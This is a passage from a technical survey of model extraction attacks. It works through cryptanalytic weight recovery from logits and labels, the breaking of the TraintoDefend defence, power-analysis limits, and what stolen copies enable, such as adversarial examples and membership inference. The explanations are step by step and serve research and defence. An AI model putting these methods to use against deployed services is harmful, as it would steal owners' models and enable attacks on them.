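*f*(*x*, *y*) = 3·ReLU(2*x* + *y* − 4) + ReLU(*x* − *y* + 1)

The attacker knows that the network has this form but doesn't know the numbers. Jagielski and colleagues recover networks with one hidden layer in four steps.

The attacker first looks for critical points, the inputs at which a unit switches on or off and the function has a kink. With *y* fixed at 0, the output has slope 1 near *x* = 0 and slope 7 near *x* = 4. The two lines, *x* + 1 and 7*x* − 11, meet at *x* = 2, where both equal 3. The attacker queries that point, gets 3, and concludes that the interval contains a single kink, at exactly 2. If there had been two kinks, the output there would almost certainly have differed from 3, and the attacker would have split the interval and tried again. Binary search needs about one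 query per bit of precision, whereas this method gets more than 20 bits from a handful of queries. The same search finds the second unit's kink at *x* = −1.

The change of slope at a kink gives the unit's weights. Crossing (2, 0) in the *x* direction changes the slope from 1 to 7, a difference of 6. Crossing it in the *y* direction changes the slope from −1 to 2, a difference of 3. The other unit is on throughout, so its contribution to the slope cancels out. The first unit's weights are therefore in the ratio 2 to 1, apart from their signs. To compare the signs, the attacker increases *x* and *y* together. The slope then changes by 9, which is 6 + 3, so the weights have the same sign; opposite signs would have given 3. At the second kink, the changes are 1, 1 and 0, so that unit's weights are equal in size and opposite in sign.

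Because of scaling symmetry, the attacker can set each unit's first weight to 1. The positions of the kinks then give the biases. The first unit computes either *x* + ½*y* − 2 or its negative, and the second computes either *x* − *y* + 1 or its negative.

The attacker can't tell from the slope changes on which side of its kink each unit is active. To find out, the attacker calculates the point where both expressions are zero, (1, 2), and moves away from it so that only one expression changes. At (2, 3) the second expression is still zero and the output is 9, while in the opposite direction, at (0, 1), the output is 0. The first unit is therefore active on the side of (2, 3), where *x* + ½*y* − 2 is positive, so this expression has the right sign. For the second unit, the attacker compares (2, 0), where the output is 3, with (0, 4), where it is 0, and finds that *x* − *y* + 1 also has the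 right sign. For this step, the network generally needs at least as many inputs as hidden units, because otherwise the attacker can't change one expression while holding the others fixed.

Only the output weights remain, and these follow from linear equations. At (2, 3) the first unit outputs 1.5 and the network 9, so its output weight is 6. At (2, 0) the second unit outputs 3 and the network 3, so its output weight is 1. The copy is

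6·ReLU(*x* + ½*y* − 2) + ReLU(*x* − *y* + 1)

which has different weights from the victim but gives the same output for every *x* and *y*.

### Results with one hidden layer

Jagielski and colleagues ran this attack on handwritten-digit classifiers with 784 inputs, one per pixel. The oracle returned logits as 64-bit numbers. They also tested a hybrid attack that uses training to repair some numerical errors.

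| Weights and biases | Queries | Agreement on 10,000 test digits, direct attack | Agreement, hybrid attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 150,000 | 100% | – |
| 25,000 | 300,000 | 100% | – |
| 50,000 | 600,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1.2 million | 99.98% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 2.4 million | – | 99.95% |
| 400,000 | 4.8 million | – | 99.31% |

The attack needs about 12 queries per parameter, regardless of the victim model's task. Extracting the smallest digit classifier therefore took about as many queries as the attempt to copy a large image classifier using a tenth of ImageNet.

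The recovered weights are better evidence of functional equivalence than agreement on test digits, since even 100% agreement wouldn't establish it. The recovered first layer matched the victim's to an average precision of 23 bits, with an average error of 0.0000009 for one network. Batina and colleagues had earlier recovered a network of similar size from a chip's electromagnetic emissions, with an average error of 0.0025.

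The direct attack failed more often on larger networks because about one slope measurement in 10,000 went wrong. A single wrong weight does little harm by itself, but the attacker also uses it to calculate the unit's bias, and a wrong bias affects every input on which the unit is on. The hybrid attack keeps the recovered first-layer weights, adds an adjustable correction to the biases, and trains the correction and the output layer by gradient descent. In one network with 128 hidden units, this raised agreement from 80% to 99.75%. (That network can't have been among the five behind the 99.98% average in the table, since a single result of 80% would have pulled the average down to 96% or less.)

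Gradient descent works much better here than in ordinary extraction because most of the weights are already right. Students in the distillation experiments by Stanton and colleagues likewise reached almost perfect agreement with the teacher only when they started near its weights.

### Deeper networks

Jagielski and colleagues expected three difficulties with networks that have more layers. A kink doesn't show which layer its unit belongs to. The attacker can't set a deeper unit's inputs directly, because they are the outputs of other units. And small errors in one layer's weights cause larger errors in the next.

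In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov compared a neural network to a block cipher, an encryption method that alternates simple linear and nonlinear steps, and recovered the network's weights one layer at a time. An attacker who knows the first layer can calculate its outputs for any input and treat them as the inputs of a smaller network. In each layer, the attack first recovers every unit's signature, meaning its weights up to an unknown factor that may be negative, and then the sign of that factor.

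An attacker can rarely recover a deeper unit's whole signature from one critical point, because units in the previous layer that are off there contribute nothing. Suppose a unit has incoming weights 2, −1 and 4. A critical point where the third input is zero gives only the ratio 2 : −1, and another where the first input is zero gives only −1 : 4. The attacker has to work out that both points belong to the same unit before combining the ratios into 2 : −1 : 4.

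According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), the 2020 attack extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in less than an hour, using about 3 million queries. Its weakness was in finding the sign of each unit. When a layer is too wide for the attacker to move one unit at a time, the attack tries every combination of signs, which is about 18 billion billion for a layer of 64 units.

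At Eurocrypt 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with a polynomial-time method. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*. At a critical point, the attacker makes a small change to the input that moves the target unit by Δ and each other unit in the layer by only about Δ/√*d*, where *d* is the layer's width. On the side where the target unit is on, its share of the change passes through the ReLU, so the layer's total change is about 1.4 times as large as on the other side, and the final output usually changes more too. Later layers can hide this difference at any one critical point, so the attacker takes a vote over many of them.

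Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported results for a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1.2 million parameters, but they assumed that the attacker already had the signatures. When Foerster and colleagues tested the whole procedure, signature recovery failed beyond the third layer. For some units, the vote on the sign also stayed close no matter how many critical points they added.

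Liu and colleagues found two reasons why signature recovery failed. The attacker solves a set of linear equations for each unit, but in deep layers these equations often contain too little independent information to determine the weights, so the original attack returned wrong ones. The attack also misassigned units in later layers to the layer under attack. This can happen when the same units in the layer between are active at several critical points, because that layer then acts as a single linear step and the later unit looks like a unit one layer earlier. After correcting both problems and improving the sign step, they extracted trained networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each from raw outputs alone.

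They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's output was within 0.036% of the victim's on 73% of the input space. One source of the remaining error is weights that the attack can't reach. Consider the unit

ReLU(*x* − 1 + *w*·ReLU(*x* − 2))

for positive *w*. Its own kink is at *x* = 1, where the inner unit is off, so the slope change there contains no information about *w*. But *w* affects the output whenever *x* is above 2. This makes it different from the hidden symmetries described earlier, where the unknown weight has no effect on any input.

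### How papers define approximate equivalence

Numerical weight recovery is never perfect, so papers use some version of (ε, δ)-functional equivalence. This allows outputs to differ by up to ε, with larger differences on a fraction δ of inputs. Later papers changed how the difference is measured and which inputs are considered.

Liu and colleagues divide the difference by the victim's output:

Pr[|(*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)) / *f*(*x*)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

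This can change whether a copy passes. Suppose ε = 0.01. If the victim outputs 500 and the copy 501, the copy fails the original test but passes the relative one, because the error is 0.2%. If the victim outputs 0.010 and the copy 0.012, the copy passes the original test but fails the relative one. The relative test has an advantage for a network with a single output whose sign decides the class, since any relative error below 100% leaves the class unchanged.

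*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the absolute difference, but over a chosen evaluation distribution. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines functional equivalence as equal outputs everywhere and reports an upper bound on the error with δ = 0, so the error may not exceed that bound on any input.

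| Paper | What counts as a match | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | Outputs within ε | Up to a share δ of a set of inputs |
| Liu and colleagues | Outputs within a fraction ε of the victim's | Up to a share δ of a set of inputs |
| Wu and colleagues | Outputs within ε | Up to a share δ under a chosen distribution |
| Shen and colleagues | Equal outputs; measured as outputs within ε | None |
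| Ito and colleagues (2026) | Same label | Up to a share ε under a chosen distribution |

Papers use the term "functional equivalence" for very different results. The eight-layer extraction from raw outputs had an ε of 0.00036 but a δ of 0.27. In the label-only version, ε limits how often the models disagree, as δ does elsewhere. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim of functional equivalence without both tolerances and the set of inputs.

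### Recovery from labels alone

When the oracle returns only labels, the attacker can't see slope changes directly but can find where the decision boundary bends, which it does wherever it crosses a point where a unit switches. With three inputs, the boundary is a surface made of flat pieces that meet along straight creases. Each crease caused by a first-layer unit lies in the plane where that unit switches. Two different creases from the same unit determine the plane, and the plane's tilt gives the unit's weights up to a factor. The attacker can apply the same method to deeper units after recovering the layers before them.

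Chen and colleagues published the first such attack in 2024, but it took exponential time and worked only on limited kinds of network. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented an attack that they said runs in polynomial time.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) challenged that claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* The attack can recover a unit only if the attacker finds inputs where the unit switches between on and off, and some units rarely switch. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 units per hidden layer on images of digits and clothing, and measured how often each unit was on for random Gaussian inputs. The probability of switching for the unit in each layer that stayed on or off most consistently fell exponentially with depth.

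The search found a unit's creases at a rate proportional to 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of inputs for which the unit is on. This value is 0.5 for a unit that is on for half of inputs and 0.000002 for one that is off for only one input in a million, so the attacker has to collect about 250,000 times as many creases to find one from the second unit.

The attacker can safely leave dead units out of the copy, but a persistent unit, which is always on, affects every later layer, and missing even one introduces errors that can stop the attack. Ito and colleagues proposed cross-layer extraction to address this problem. An always-on ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so its weights merge with those of the next layer into a single linear step. The attacker recovers this merged step from kinks in the next layer, and the copy matches the victim as long as the unit stays on.

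The networks built from narrow bumps show that no attack can run in polynomial time on every network. The 2025 paper also found a similar obstacle in ordinarily trained networks.

The other obstacle was recovering the signs. The 2025 attack follows the decision boundary in both directions from a crease and measures how soon a later unit switches. This takes so many queries that the researchers tested it on trained networks only with access to the internals. They later demonstrated a complete label-only attack, but on an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 units. Its weights were orthogonal, and its biases kept each hidden unit on about half the time, which makes sign recovery much easier.

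In September 2026, Ito and colleagues replaced the walk with a calculation on creases that the attacker has already collected. On the side of a crease where the unit is on, its weights help set the tilt of the decision boundary, so that side's tilt tends to line up more strongly with the weights, in one direction or the other. Comparing the two sides over about 50 creases is usually enough to find the unit's sign. In a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units, the method got 506 of 510 signs right in the second to fifth layers, compared with 337 for the walk on the same creases. Both methods started from exact signatures and exact earlier layers in this test.

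The team then ran the complete attack, using only labels, on four trained classifiers with 16 units in each hidden layer.

| Victim | Hidden units recovered | Queries | Label agreement on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 hidden layers | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| Digits, 6 hidden layers | 93 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Clothing, 4 hidden layers | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
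| Clothing, 6 hidden layers | 95 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

The units it missed were off for at least 99% of Gaussian inputs. There were no persistent units, so the experiment didn't test the problem the team had raised a year earlier.

The attack used nearly all its queries to collect creases. Each crease took about 265,000 queries because measuring the boundary's tilt on both sides requires a separate search for the boundary along each of the 784 input directions. The victim networks have only about 14,000 parameters, but at Google's minimum price for predictions in 2016, copying one with four hidden layers would cost about $2.7 million, and one with six about $53 million.

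### Agreement without the right weights

Label agreement of 98% on Gaussian noise measures fidelity on an unusual distribution and does not by itself establish functional equivalence. A digit classifier might assign most noise images to one or two classes, in which case a copy that always gave the most common label could score well. Ordinary substitutes can also reach 98% agreement on their own test data without being functionally equivalent.

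But noise isn't necessarily an easy test, since the substitutes in the Fashion-MNIST experiment agreed with their victim much less on noise than on test images. Ito and colleagues also compared the recovered weights with the true ones. After they rescaled each hidden unit's weights to length 1, the largest distance between a recovered set and the true one was 0.0000093. This is much stronger evidence of a near-exact copy than the agreement figures are.

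But it doesn't account for all the disagreement. Ito and colleagues suggest numerical errors and missing units as possible causes, but the victim with the lowest agreement had no missing units. The comparison covers only the hidden layers' weights, so errors in the biases or the output layer could explain the other 1.5%.

*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that high agreement doesn't show that the weights are right. The attack recovers some weight directions by the geometric method, then estimates the biases and trains the rest of the network on the victim's labels. The experiments used the victim's gradients, hidden values and true weights at several stages, so they don't show what an attacker with only labels could do. On the two smallest artificial victims, 40 runs reached between 98.9% and 99.92% agreement on 5,000 fresh inputs.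 The sign step got more signs wrong when it couldn't use the victim's weights, yet the final agreement was still high. The later training can evidently make up for wrong signs on the inputs tested.

Accurate weight directions don't guarantee agreement with the victim, because the attacker must also recover the signs, biases and output layer correctly. For two victims trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the reconstructed networks agreed with the victim on only 56% and 58% of inputs. They still matched the victims' outputs more closely than ordinary distillation did on three measures.

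### Relaxing the assumptions

Most of these attacks assume that the victim is a fully connected ReLU network with a known architecture, that it computes in high precision, and that the attacker can submit any real numbers as inputs. Many also need the raw outputs. Researchers have relaxed several of these assumptions, usually one or two at a time.

Shen and colleagues no longer assumed that the attacker knows the architecture. Their attack guesses a layer's width, starting from one unit, and checks for signs that the guess is wrong. If the guess is too large, the extra units appear to have weights of exactly zero in the next layer. If it is too small, the sign test from the toy network fails, because moving one unit's input also disturbs units that the attacker hasn't found yet.

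The attack recovered both the architecture and the weights of a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 units. It took 8.4 million queries and 44 minutes, and the bound on the output error was about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. On a smaller network with three hidden layers, the version based on the sign test took 18.7 seconds, while the 2020 attack, which was given the architecture, took 17.3 seconds. Hiding the architecture therefore provides little protection for networks of this kind. For three networks in the paper, the version based on zero weights was given the correct signs instead of recovering them, so those results are less complete.

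Chen and colleagues extended the attack to PReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a learned slope instead of replacing them with zero. Because a PReLU still responds to negative inputs, the toy network's sign test no longer works. They recovered the sign and the slope together by comparing how the network behaves on the two sides of a kink. They also adapted the attack to services that return only the top few probabilities instead of raw outputs. Other papers from 2026 cover convolutional networks and graph neural networks.

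The attacks depend more on high precision, because they measure slopes from tiny differences between outputs. In a 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart, so a slope measured over a distance of 0.01 can be wrong by 0.1. The 64-bit format reduces this error to about 0.00000000000002. Rounding only the final output hinders the attacks less. Wu and colleagues cite an attack by Noman and colleagues that overcomes this rounding by measuring slopes over longer distances.

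A defence built into training has also failed. TraintoDefend, published in 2025, pushes units towards similar weights so that they switch on together and blur each other's slope changes. The paper reported that existing attacks couldn't extract the protected networks in 48 hours. But Wu and colleagues found that units with similar weights rarely switched together over the small distances that the attack uses. The old attack had failed because it assigned two critical points to the same unit if about ten of the 784 weights matched, so it mixed up similar units.

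Comparing all the weights and the bias raised recovery of first-layer signatures from 0% to 100% in six protected networks, with relative errors of at most 0.0000002. The experiment recovered only these signatures, not a complete copy of the network, but the first layer was the one the defence protected.

### Limits of power analysis

An attacker who has the device can also try to read the weights from its power use instead of inferring them from queries. Published attacks have recovered some weights this way. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method could recover a whole network. They simulated noise-free power traces that reveal how many bits change each time the device updates a running sum. The attacker knew the architecture and tried every plausible value for each weight in turn, keeping the one that best explained the traces.

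Fewer than ten such traces are enough to recover the key of the AES cipher. For an image classifier with eight layers, even 150,000 traces did not recover every weight exactly. Rounding is one of the main reasons. The classifier used 16-bit numbers, and multiplying an input by the correct weight or by a neighbouring value gave the same rounded product about a quarter of the time. Adding the product to a much larger running sum can also erase a difference between products. Weights in deeper layers are also harder to recover because the values in those layers vary less between inputs, which leaves the attacker less to compare.

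Matching the victim's accuracy was much easier, taking 5,000 ideal traces for the eight-layer classifier and 20,000 for the larger VGG-11. Even 200,000 weren't enough for ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by the paper's count. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than 10 million traces.

These results come from one way of using power measurements, and a better method might recover more. But they show that an attacker can have a working copy of a model long before having its exact weights, even when measuring the computation itself.

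### Distance from deployed models

| Attack | Oracle returns | Largest or deepest victim here | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, hybrid | Logits | One hidden layer, 400,000 parameters | 99.31% agreement on test digits |
| Liu and colleagues | Raw output | Eight hidden layers of 8 units | Output within 0.036% on 73% of the input space |
| Shen and colleagues | Raw output | Two hidden layers of 64 units, architecture unknown | Output error of at most 0.000000013 |
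| Ito and colleagues (2026) | Labels | Six hidden layers of 16 units | 99.7–99.9% agreement on Gaussian noise |

In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy of a large image classifier that had about 14,000 times as many weights as the victim models in the label-only demonstration. Qaiss and colleagues consider the query attacks inapplicable to their own convolutional networks, which are larger, use 16-bit arithmetic and don't narrow from layer to layer.

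Input restrictions are another obstacle. An image service normally accepts only whole brightness levels from 0 to 255, but these attacks rely on changing a pixel by a tiny fraction of a level, and the Gaussian inputs in the label-only experiments include negative brightness. Language models fit the attacks' assumptions even less well. They accept word fragments rather than arbitrary numbers, and their attention layers multiply computed values together, so the function isn't piecewise linear and its slopes don't stay constant between kinks.

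## Tests of what a copy is good for

Against larger victims, attackers have to settle for an inexact copy, which may still be good enough for their purpose.

### Replacing a paid service

A free-rider, who wants the victim's predictions without paying for them, needs task accuracy. Substitutes often repeat half of the victim's errors or fewer, but that doesn't matter to this attacker. The copy may not save any money, though.

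Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, estimated the costs for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They treated the images as free, since anyone can download pictures of cats and trucks, and left out the cost of training. Labelling all 60,000 images would cost about $2,000 through Google's labelling service or $2,400 through Amazon's. One published attack avoids real images altogether by generating artificial ones, but it takes 20 million queries. To beat the $2,400 bill, each query would have to cost less than

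$2,400 / 20,000,000 = $0.00012

At Google's minimum price for predictions in 2016, those queries would cost $10,000.

An attacker with 3,000 real images could pay up to $0.80 per query before reaching $2,400, but this compares the cost of a weak copy with that of a strong victim. Shafran and colleagues also measured the accuracy of copies trained on the victim's answers to part of its own training data, both for CIFAR-10 and for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

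| Share of the training data queried | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Victim itself | 95.54% | 83.64% |

The 3,000 images are only 5% of the dataset, so a copy trained on them would probably be less than 79% accurate.

A fairer comparison is between two ways of labelling the same images. Labelling 30,000 images would cost $1,200 with Amazon's labellers and $15 with a victim that charged Google's 2016 price. At that price the attacker saves a lot on labels but gets almost nothing else from the victim. Copies trained on the victim's probabilities, on its hard labels and on the dataset's true labels were almost equally accurate and learned at the same speed. Probabilities helped only attackers who had little realistic data. Free-riding is therefore most worthwhile where labels are expensive, as in medicine, and the attacker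 already has suitable inputs.

Unrelated images are a poor replacement for suitable ones. Adding queries with unrelated images raised the copy's accuracy by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of it. As a defense, Shafran and colleagues altered the victim model to give plausible but false answers to unfamiliar inputs. The extra queries then helped much less and sometimes made the copy worse.

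Some free-riders also need individual decisions to stay the same. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, made thousands of variants of each extracted copy by randomly switching off a small share of its units. On chest X-rays, the variants agreed with the victim about 96% of the time, and none differed from the reference model on more than 4.35% of images. Yet for at least 30% of the X-rays, some variant gave a different answer. This is possible because the variants disagree about different patients. For example, 20 variants that each change a different 2% of answers would together affect 40%. The 30% figure overstates the risk from any single copy, but it shows that fidelity doesn't determine which patients get a different answer. On census data, the gap between the shares of white and Black people who got a positive prediction also varied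 between variants.

### Making adversarial examples

An attacker who makes adversarial examples on a copy wants them to fool the victim too. If *x* is an ordinary input and *x*′ the altered version, then

transferability = Pr[label(*f*(*x*′)) ≠ label(*f*(*x*)), given that label(*g*(*x*′)) ≠ label(*g*(*x*))]

where *f* is the victim and *g* the copy. Oliynyk and colleagues use this definition in their 2025 review, although a misprint in their formula compares the victim's answer on *x*′ with itself.

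The simplest way to make *x*′ is the fast gradient sign method. It changes every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction increases the copy's loss:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇loss)

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.3 shifts each pixel by about 77 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps but keeps the total change to each pixel within ε.

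Papernot and colleagues tried the simple method on commercial services in 2016. They uploaded handwritten digits to MetaMind, which trained a network that was 94.97% accurate and returned only labels. Starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, they built up 6,400 queries and trained a substitute on the answers. The substitute was only 67% accurate, but MetaMind's network mislabelled 78.72% of the digits they altered using it, with ε at 0.3. A substitute that started from 150 standard test digits was 81.20% accurate and raised the error rate to 84.24%. Even logistic regression substitutes produced error rates of 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google.

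Jagielski and colleagues tested the networks they had extracted with their hybrid attack. Adversarial examples made on these copies transferred 100% of the time to victims with 50,000 to 400,000 parameters. The permitted changes were much smaller than MetaMind's, at 0.1 for digits and 0.03 for CIFAR-10 photographs. One would expect such a high rate, because a nearly equivalent copy has nearly the same slopes and decision boundaries as the victim. However, the team reported no results for ordinary substitutes of the same victims, so it is unclear how much of the 100% depends on near-equivalence.

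A copy doesn't need to be perfectly equivalent to its victim for its adversarial examples to transfer. The largest copy disagreed with its victim on 0.69% of test digits, but its adversarial examples always transferred. Qaiss and colleagues likewise found that approximate weights recovered from simulated power measurements can be good enough to produce adversarial examples that transfer.

### What predicts transfer

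Papernot and colleagues concluded that a substitute's accuracy does not correlate strongly with its transferability. In their traffic-sign experiment, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy matched or exceeded the transferability of two with 71.42%. But in their results for nine substitute architectures on handwritten digits, the correlation is 0.88, or 0.81 without the substitute that shared the victim's architecture. The least accurate of the nine (69%) had a transferability of 47%, and the most accurate (83%) had 76%.

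*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) also found a positive correlation between the substitute's accuracy and the success rate of transferred adversarial examples. As the diffusion-based attack went from 10,000 to 200,000 queries on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 84.22% to 87.8% and transfer success rose from 68.79% to 99.32%. Accuracy is a poor guide to how much transfer to expect, since it rose by less than four points while transfer success rose by more than 30.

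Both experiments measured accuracy, which is only a proxy for fidelity. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (Moshruba and Parsa, 2026) measured fidelity directly. It tested four attacks, which differ in how they generate new queries, on victims that returned only labels. In the table, "non-targeted transfer" is the share of altered images that changed the victim's label, and "targeted transfer" is the share that the victim assigned to a class the attacker chose.

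| Victim and way of generating queries | Agreement on test images | Agreement on random noise | Non-targeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one step along the copy's gradient | 96.1% | 60.0% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| Digits, small steps away from the current label | 87.0% | 21.1% | 12.0% | 1.0% |
| Digits, larger steps towards random classes | 98.4% | 62.1% | 71.2% | 50.3% |
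| Digits, random brightness shifts | 83.4% | 30.9% | 25.2% | 6.6% |
| Clothing, one step along the copy's gradient | 77.5% | 66.3% | 84.0% | 27.9% |
| Clothing, small steps away from the current label | 78.7% | 35.1% | 73.3% | 24.3% |
| Clothing, larger steps towards random classes | 80.7% | 66.6% | 85.5% | 53.7% |
| Clothing, random brightness shifts | 72.8% | 63.2% | 63.5% | 12.1% |

For victims of the same kind, test agreement is at best a rough guide to transfer. The two most faithful copies of the digit classifier differ by only 2.3 points in test agreement, but one has more than four times the targeted transfer of the other. Test agreement does not predict transfer between datasets, since the clothing copies have lower fidelity than the digit copies but mostly higher transfer. Agreement on noise is no more reliable. On CIFAR-10, where all four copies were poor, ranking them by agreement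 on noise exactly reverses their ranking by non-targeted transfer.

In another experiment, Moshruba and Parsa copied a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in on-off pulses. This victim turned each pixel's brightness into random pulses, so it could label the same image differently on different tries. One attacker queried it once per image, and another queried it five times per image and kept the most common label. Both copies agreed with the victim on about 90% of test digits, but querying five times raised targeted transfer from 1.9% to 12.0%. Non-targeted transfer rose from 24.5% to 63.6%, though some of that is a measurement effect, because the victim's random label changes count as successes.

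These results suggest that agreement near the decision boundary matters more than agreement on ordinary images. A targeted attack in particular requires knowing which class lies beyond each boundary. But the evidence is indirect, because the experiments measured transfer and not the position of the boundary. The best attack in the table also trained the copy on images altered with the same step size and limit as the adversarial examples in the test, so its success may partly reflect fidelity on that kind of input.

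### Why transfer rates from different papers don't compare

Oliynyk and colleagues collected the limits on pixel changes (ε) from 12 papers and found that they ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. Transferability depends heavily on this limit. With one setting of their attack, Papernot and colleagues measured transferability of 22.35% at an ε of 0.25 and 85.22% at 0.5.

At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture with brightness between 0 and 1 into a uniform grey rectangle without using a copy. A digit classifier will put that rectangle in the same class every time, so it will mislabel about nine pictures in ten. A high score at a large ε may therefore show only that the changes have ruined the pictures. Testing random changes of the same size would help to show whether the copy contributed to the score.

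Papers also count successes differently. Suppose an attacker alters 100 digits and 80 of them fool the copy. The victim's label changes from right to wrong on 65 digits, 60 of which also fool the copy. The victim mislabels another five both before and after they are altered.

| Method of counting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oliynyk and colleagues: label changes among examples that fooled the copy | 60 / 80 | 75% |
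| Papernot and colleagues: all altered inputs that the victim mislabels | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Moshruba and Parsa: all altered inputs that change the victim's label | 65 / 100 | 65% |

The choice of test images also matters. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) normally tested only inputs that every model had classified correctly before the attack. It described a targeted attack with a limit of 4/255 (about 0.016) as an overly strict test, but one of the 12 papers used a smaller limit, 0.01.

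### Identifying training records

Membership inference relies on models behaving differently on records they trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) uses "shadow" models trained to imitate the victim. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, they can train a classifier to recognise training records from a model's outputs. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) lists the usual clues as logits, confidence, loss and sometimes the model's internal values.

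A copy can match every label and still get these clues wrong, as the copy with doubled logits does for the cat picture. If the picture does show a cat, the victim's loss is −ln(0.657) = 0.42 and the copy's is −ln(0.867) = 0.14. An attacker who treats any loss below 0.2 as a sign of membership would reach opposite conclusions from the two models. Baltz and colleagues found that variants of trained copies with a fidelity of about 92% on retinal scans still differed substantially in the probabilities they gave.

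The copy also has its own training data, the attacker's queries. If the attacker queries the victim with a patient's record and trains the copy on the answer, the copy may be confident about that record because it was trained on it. Leaving the record out avoids this problem, but then the copy may not reproduce the victim's behavior on that record, which is what the attacker wants to know.

If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can query it with the record and doesn't need a copy. A copy would be more useful when the inference requires access to internal values or many queries that the owner might notice. If the copy matched the victim's probabilities on every input, any inference from those probabilities would work equally well on either model, but this isn't guaranteed if the copy matches only the victim's labels on every input.

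There is little direct evidence that membership inference works through copies. Moshruba and Parsa, like Jagielski and colleagues, mention it as a use for extracted models, but both groups tested adversarial examples instead.

### Looking inside the copy

An attacker can look for overlearning by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's hidden values to predict something unrelated to the network's task.

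If the copy differs from the victim only in the order and scale of its hidden units, a probe can extract exactly the same information from both. Suppose two of the victim's units output 4 and 10, and a probe with weights 3 and −1 gives 3·4 − 10 = 2. If the copy's corresponding units output 2 and 20, a probe with weights 6 and −½ also gives 6·2 − ½·20 = 2.

Equal outputs alone don't guarantee this. When *x* and *y* are never negative,

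ReLU(*x* + *y*) = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*y*)

Let *x* be the number of hospital stays a patient has had and *y* the number of drugs they take. A victim built like the left side stores only the total, whereas a copy built like the right side has a separate unit for hospital stays. Someone who inspected the copy would wrongly conclude that the victim also represents hospital stays separately.

A merely accurate copy can mislead even more, because it may have learned the task from different data. If it learned to estimate ages from public photographs, it may encode the identities of people in those photographs and nothing about the people in the victim's training set. The logistic regression substitutes used to fool Google's model had no hidden units to inspect.

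*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared many image classifiers using centered kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two networks represent the same inputs, from 0 to 1. Pairs of networks scored between 0.32 and 0.57, averaging 0.45. For some kinds of attack, a model based on these scores predicted transfer with over 90% accuracy, although the results varied between subsets of the data. An attacker can't use the score to check a copy, because calculating it requires the victim's hidden-layer values.

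Inspection may be more reliable if the victim and the copy started from the same public model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) fine-tuned one Llama 3 language model separately on three datasets. The models ended up with different weights but very similar internal representations, and attacks that altered the internal values of one could work on the others. These were not extracted copies, so the experiment supports only the general idea that findings carry over between models with similar internals.

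### Which goal each use needs

| Use | Goal needed | Measure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a paid classifier | Task accuracy; also fidelity if individual decisions must stay the same | Accuracy compared with the victim's, and the cost of data, queries and training | Strong for accuracy; savings depend on prices and the data the attacker already has |
| Making adversarial examples | Fidelity near decision boundaries | Transferability at a stated ε, with random changes as a control | Strong that copies help; moderate that ordinary fidelity is a poor predictor |
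| Membership inference | Fidelity of confidence scores, including on unusual records | Success rate through the copy compared with direct queries to the victim | Weak: sound reasons to need matching scores, but little direct testing |
| Inspection of internals | Functional equivalence, with units that differ only in order and scale | Whether the same probe works on both models after alignment | Strong in theory for matching units; weak for other copies |

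## Recovering parts: architecture, hyperparameters and single layers

Some attackers want only one part or property of a model, rather than a copy. A competitor may want to know how large a language model is, and a customer of a training service may want to know one setting that the service chose. Task accuracy and fidelity can't measure success here because they score predictions, and a single number or layer doesn't make any. The right measure depends on what the attacker wants to recover.

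| What the attacker wants | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A property with a few possible values, such as the type of hidden unit | Share of exact matches, compared with guessing | 88% right where guessing gets 25% |
| A training setting that can be any positive number | Relative error: the difference divided by the true value | An estimate of 1.02 for a true value of 1 is off by 2% |
| The weights of one layer | Average error after aligning the recovered layer with the true one | An error of 0.0005 where random weights give 0.02 |
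| The total number of weights | Relative error, or whether a claimed minimum holds | "At least 100 billion" is true of a model with 400 billion, but not very informative |

### Working out a training setting

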